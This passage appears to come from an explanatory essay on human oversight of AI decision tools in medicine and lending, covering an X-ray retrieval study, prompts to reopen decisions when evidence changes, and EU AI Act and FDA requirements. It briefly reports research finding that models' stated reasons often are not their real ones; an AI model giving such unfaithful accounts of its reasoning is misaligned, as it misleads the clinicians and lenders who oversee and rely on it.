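With the retrieved X-rays, accuracy was about 70% in cases where the AI was right. Solomon and colleagues describe this as the overall accuracy, but the AI was right in two-thirds of cases, so the overall figure was closer to 55%. Accuracy with the diagnosis alone was about 52%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The extra X-rays were supposed to help when the AI was wrong, but they made no difference in those cases.

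The choice of images may be part of the problem. If the AI wrongly diagnoses fluid around the lung, the physician sees four examples of that condition and none of the disease the patient has. Showing examples of the two or three most likely diagnoses would be closer to Miller's proposal. Reference images might also be more useful when a follow-up X-ray arrives and the physician can check which examples it now resembles, but the study had no follow-up X-rays.

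### Reopening a case when a reason fails

All these designs act around the time of the first decision. A tool could instead store its reasons and prompt someone to look again when a new result contradicts one of them. Suppose a model recommended immunotherapy partly because the patient had no liver metastases. If a later scan reveals one, the tool could show the oncologist the original reason next to the new result. None of the experiments described so far tested such a prompt.

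The idea depends on the stated reasons being the real ones, and the test by Bolla and colleagues suggests they often aren't. A prompt tied to every cited fact would therefore reopen many cases where the model's recommendation hadn't changed. A better tool would rerun the model with the new fact and prompt only if the recommendation changes. In the loan example, correcting the late payments lowers the risk to about 21%, which would prompt a lender with a limit of 25% but not one with a limit of 20%.

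A prompt like this would also miss some of the most important evidence. In the lung-cancer example, the larger tumour contradicts the prediction that the drug would work, but not the reasons, which were facts about the patient before treatment. The tool would have to check for outcomes that conflict with its prediction as well as facts that conflict with its reasons.

Prompts take time, and people start to ignore them if too many are pointless. If each review takes five minutes and one in five leads to a justified change, each such change takes 25 minutes of reviewing, which is little for a cancer treatment but perhaps too much for a small loan. A prompt that includes a new recommendation could also anchor people to it, so an oncologist might switch treatment as uncritically as they had started it.

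The closest evidence comes from the neutral challenge in Yang's experiment. Its apparent effect could be due to chance, but asking people to reconsider may lead some to change their decision whether or not they should. A trial should therefore compare a prompt that names the failed reason with a plain notice that a new result has arrived, and include some results that shouldn't alter the decision.

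### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers both main examples, since its "high-risk" category includes many AI-based medical devices and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the output.

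These duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in the National Law Review.

Article 14 gives people the power to reverse an AI's output, but doesn't require anyone to reopen a decision when new evidence arrives. It also doesn't require developers to test whether their explanations improve decisions. A developer could warn users about automation bias and provide an override button without checking whether users then reject wrong recommendations more often. Article 86 of the Act may do more to get lending decisions revisited. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, including the AI's role and the main elements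 of the decision. A refused applicant who learns that late payments counted against them knows what to dispute.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software depends partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA keeps the independent review condition and asks developers to describe the software's inputs, logic and validation in terms users can follow.

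The American condition for avoiding FDA review is that professionals can review the reasons for a tool's advice. Developers don't have to show that those reasons lead to better decisions. For software that counts as a device, the FDA can ask for studies of how clinicians perform with it, but those studies usually test the tool as a whole. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations made medical students more likely to follow wrong advice. A text-based tool with the same effect could still meet the condition.
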